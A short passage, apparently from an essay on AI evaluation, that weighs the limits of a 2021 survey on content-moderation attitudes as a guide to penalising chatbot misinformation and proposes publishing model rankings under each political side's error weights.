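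The survey has limits as a guide to scoring AI. Kozyreva and colleagues told respondents what harm each post had caused, which evaluators seldom know, and they surveyed only Americans, in 2021. They also asked about removing people's posts and suspending their accounts. The questionnaire study *Attitudes toward free speech, content moderation, and punishment of misinformation spreaders* finds that people's attitudes to free speech, moderation and punishment are distinct. Lowering a chatbot's score is a different matter from these because it silences no one, so a person who opposes removing false posts might still accept a large weight for the same falsehood from a chatbot.

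An evaluator could ask people on each side to choose weights for a set of example errors, then publish how models rank under each side's weights. Buyers could ignore the disagreement if the same model came first in both rankings, and would otherwise know that their choice depended on it. The sides probably share some common ground, since majorities of Republicans, independents and Democrats chose to remove Holocaust denial.
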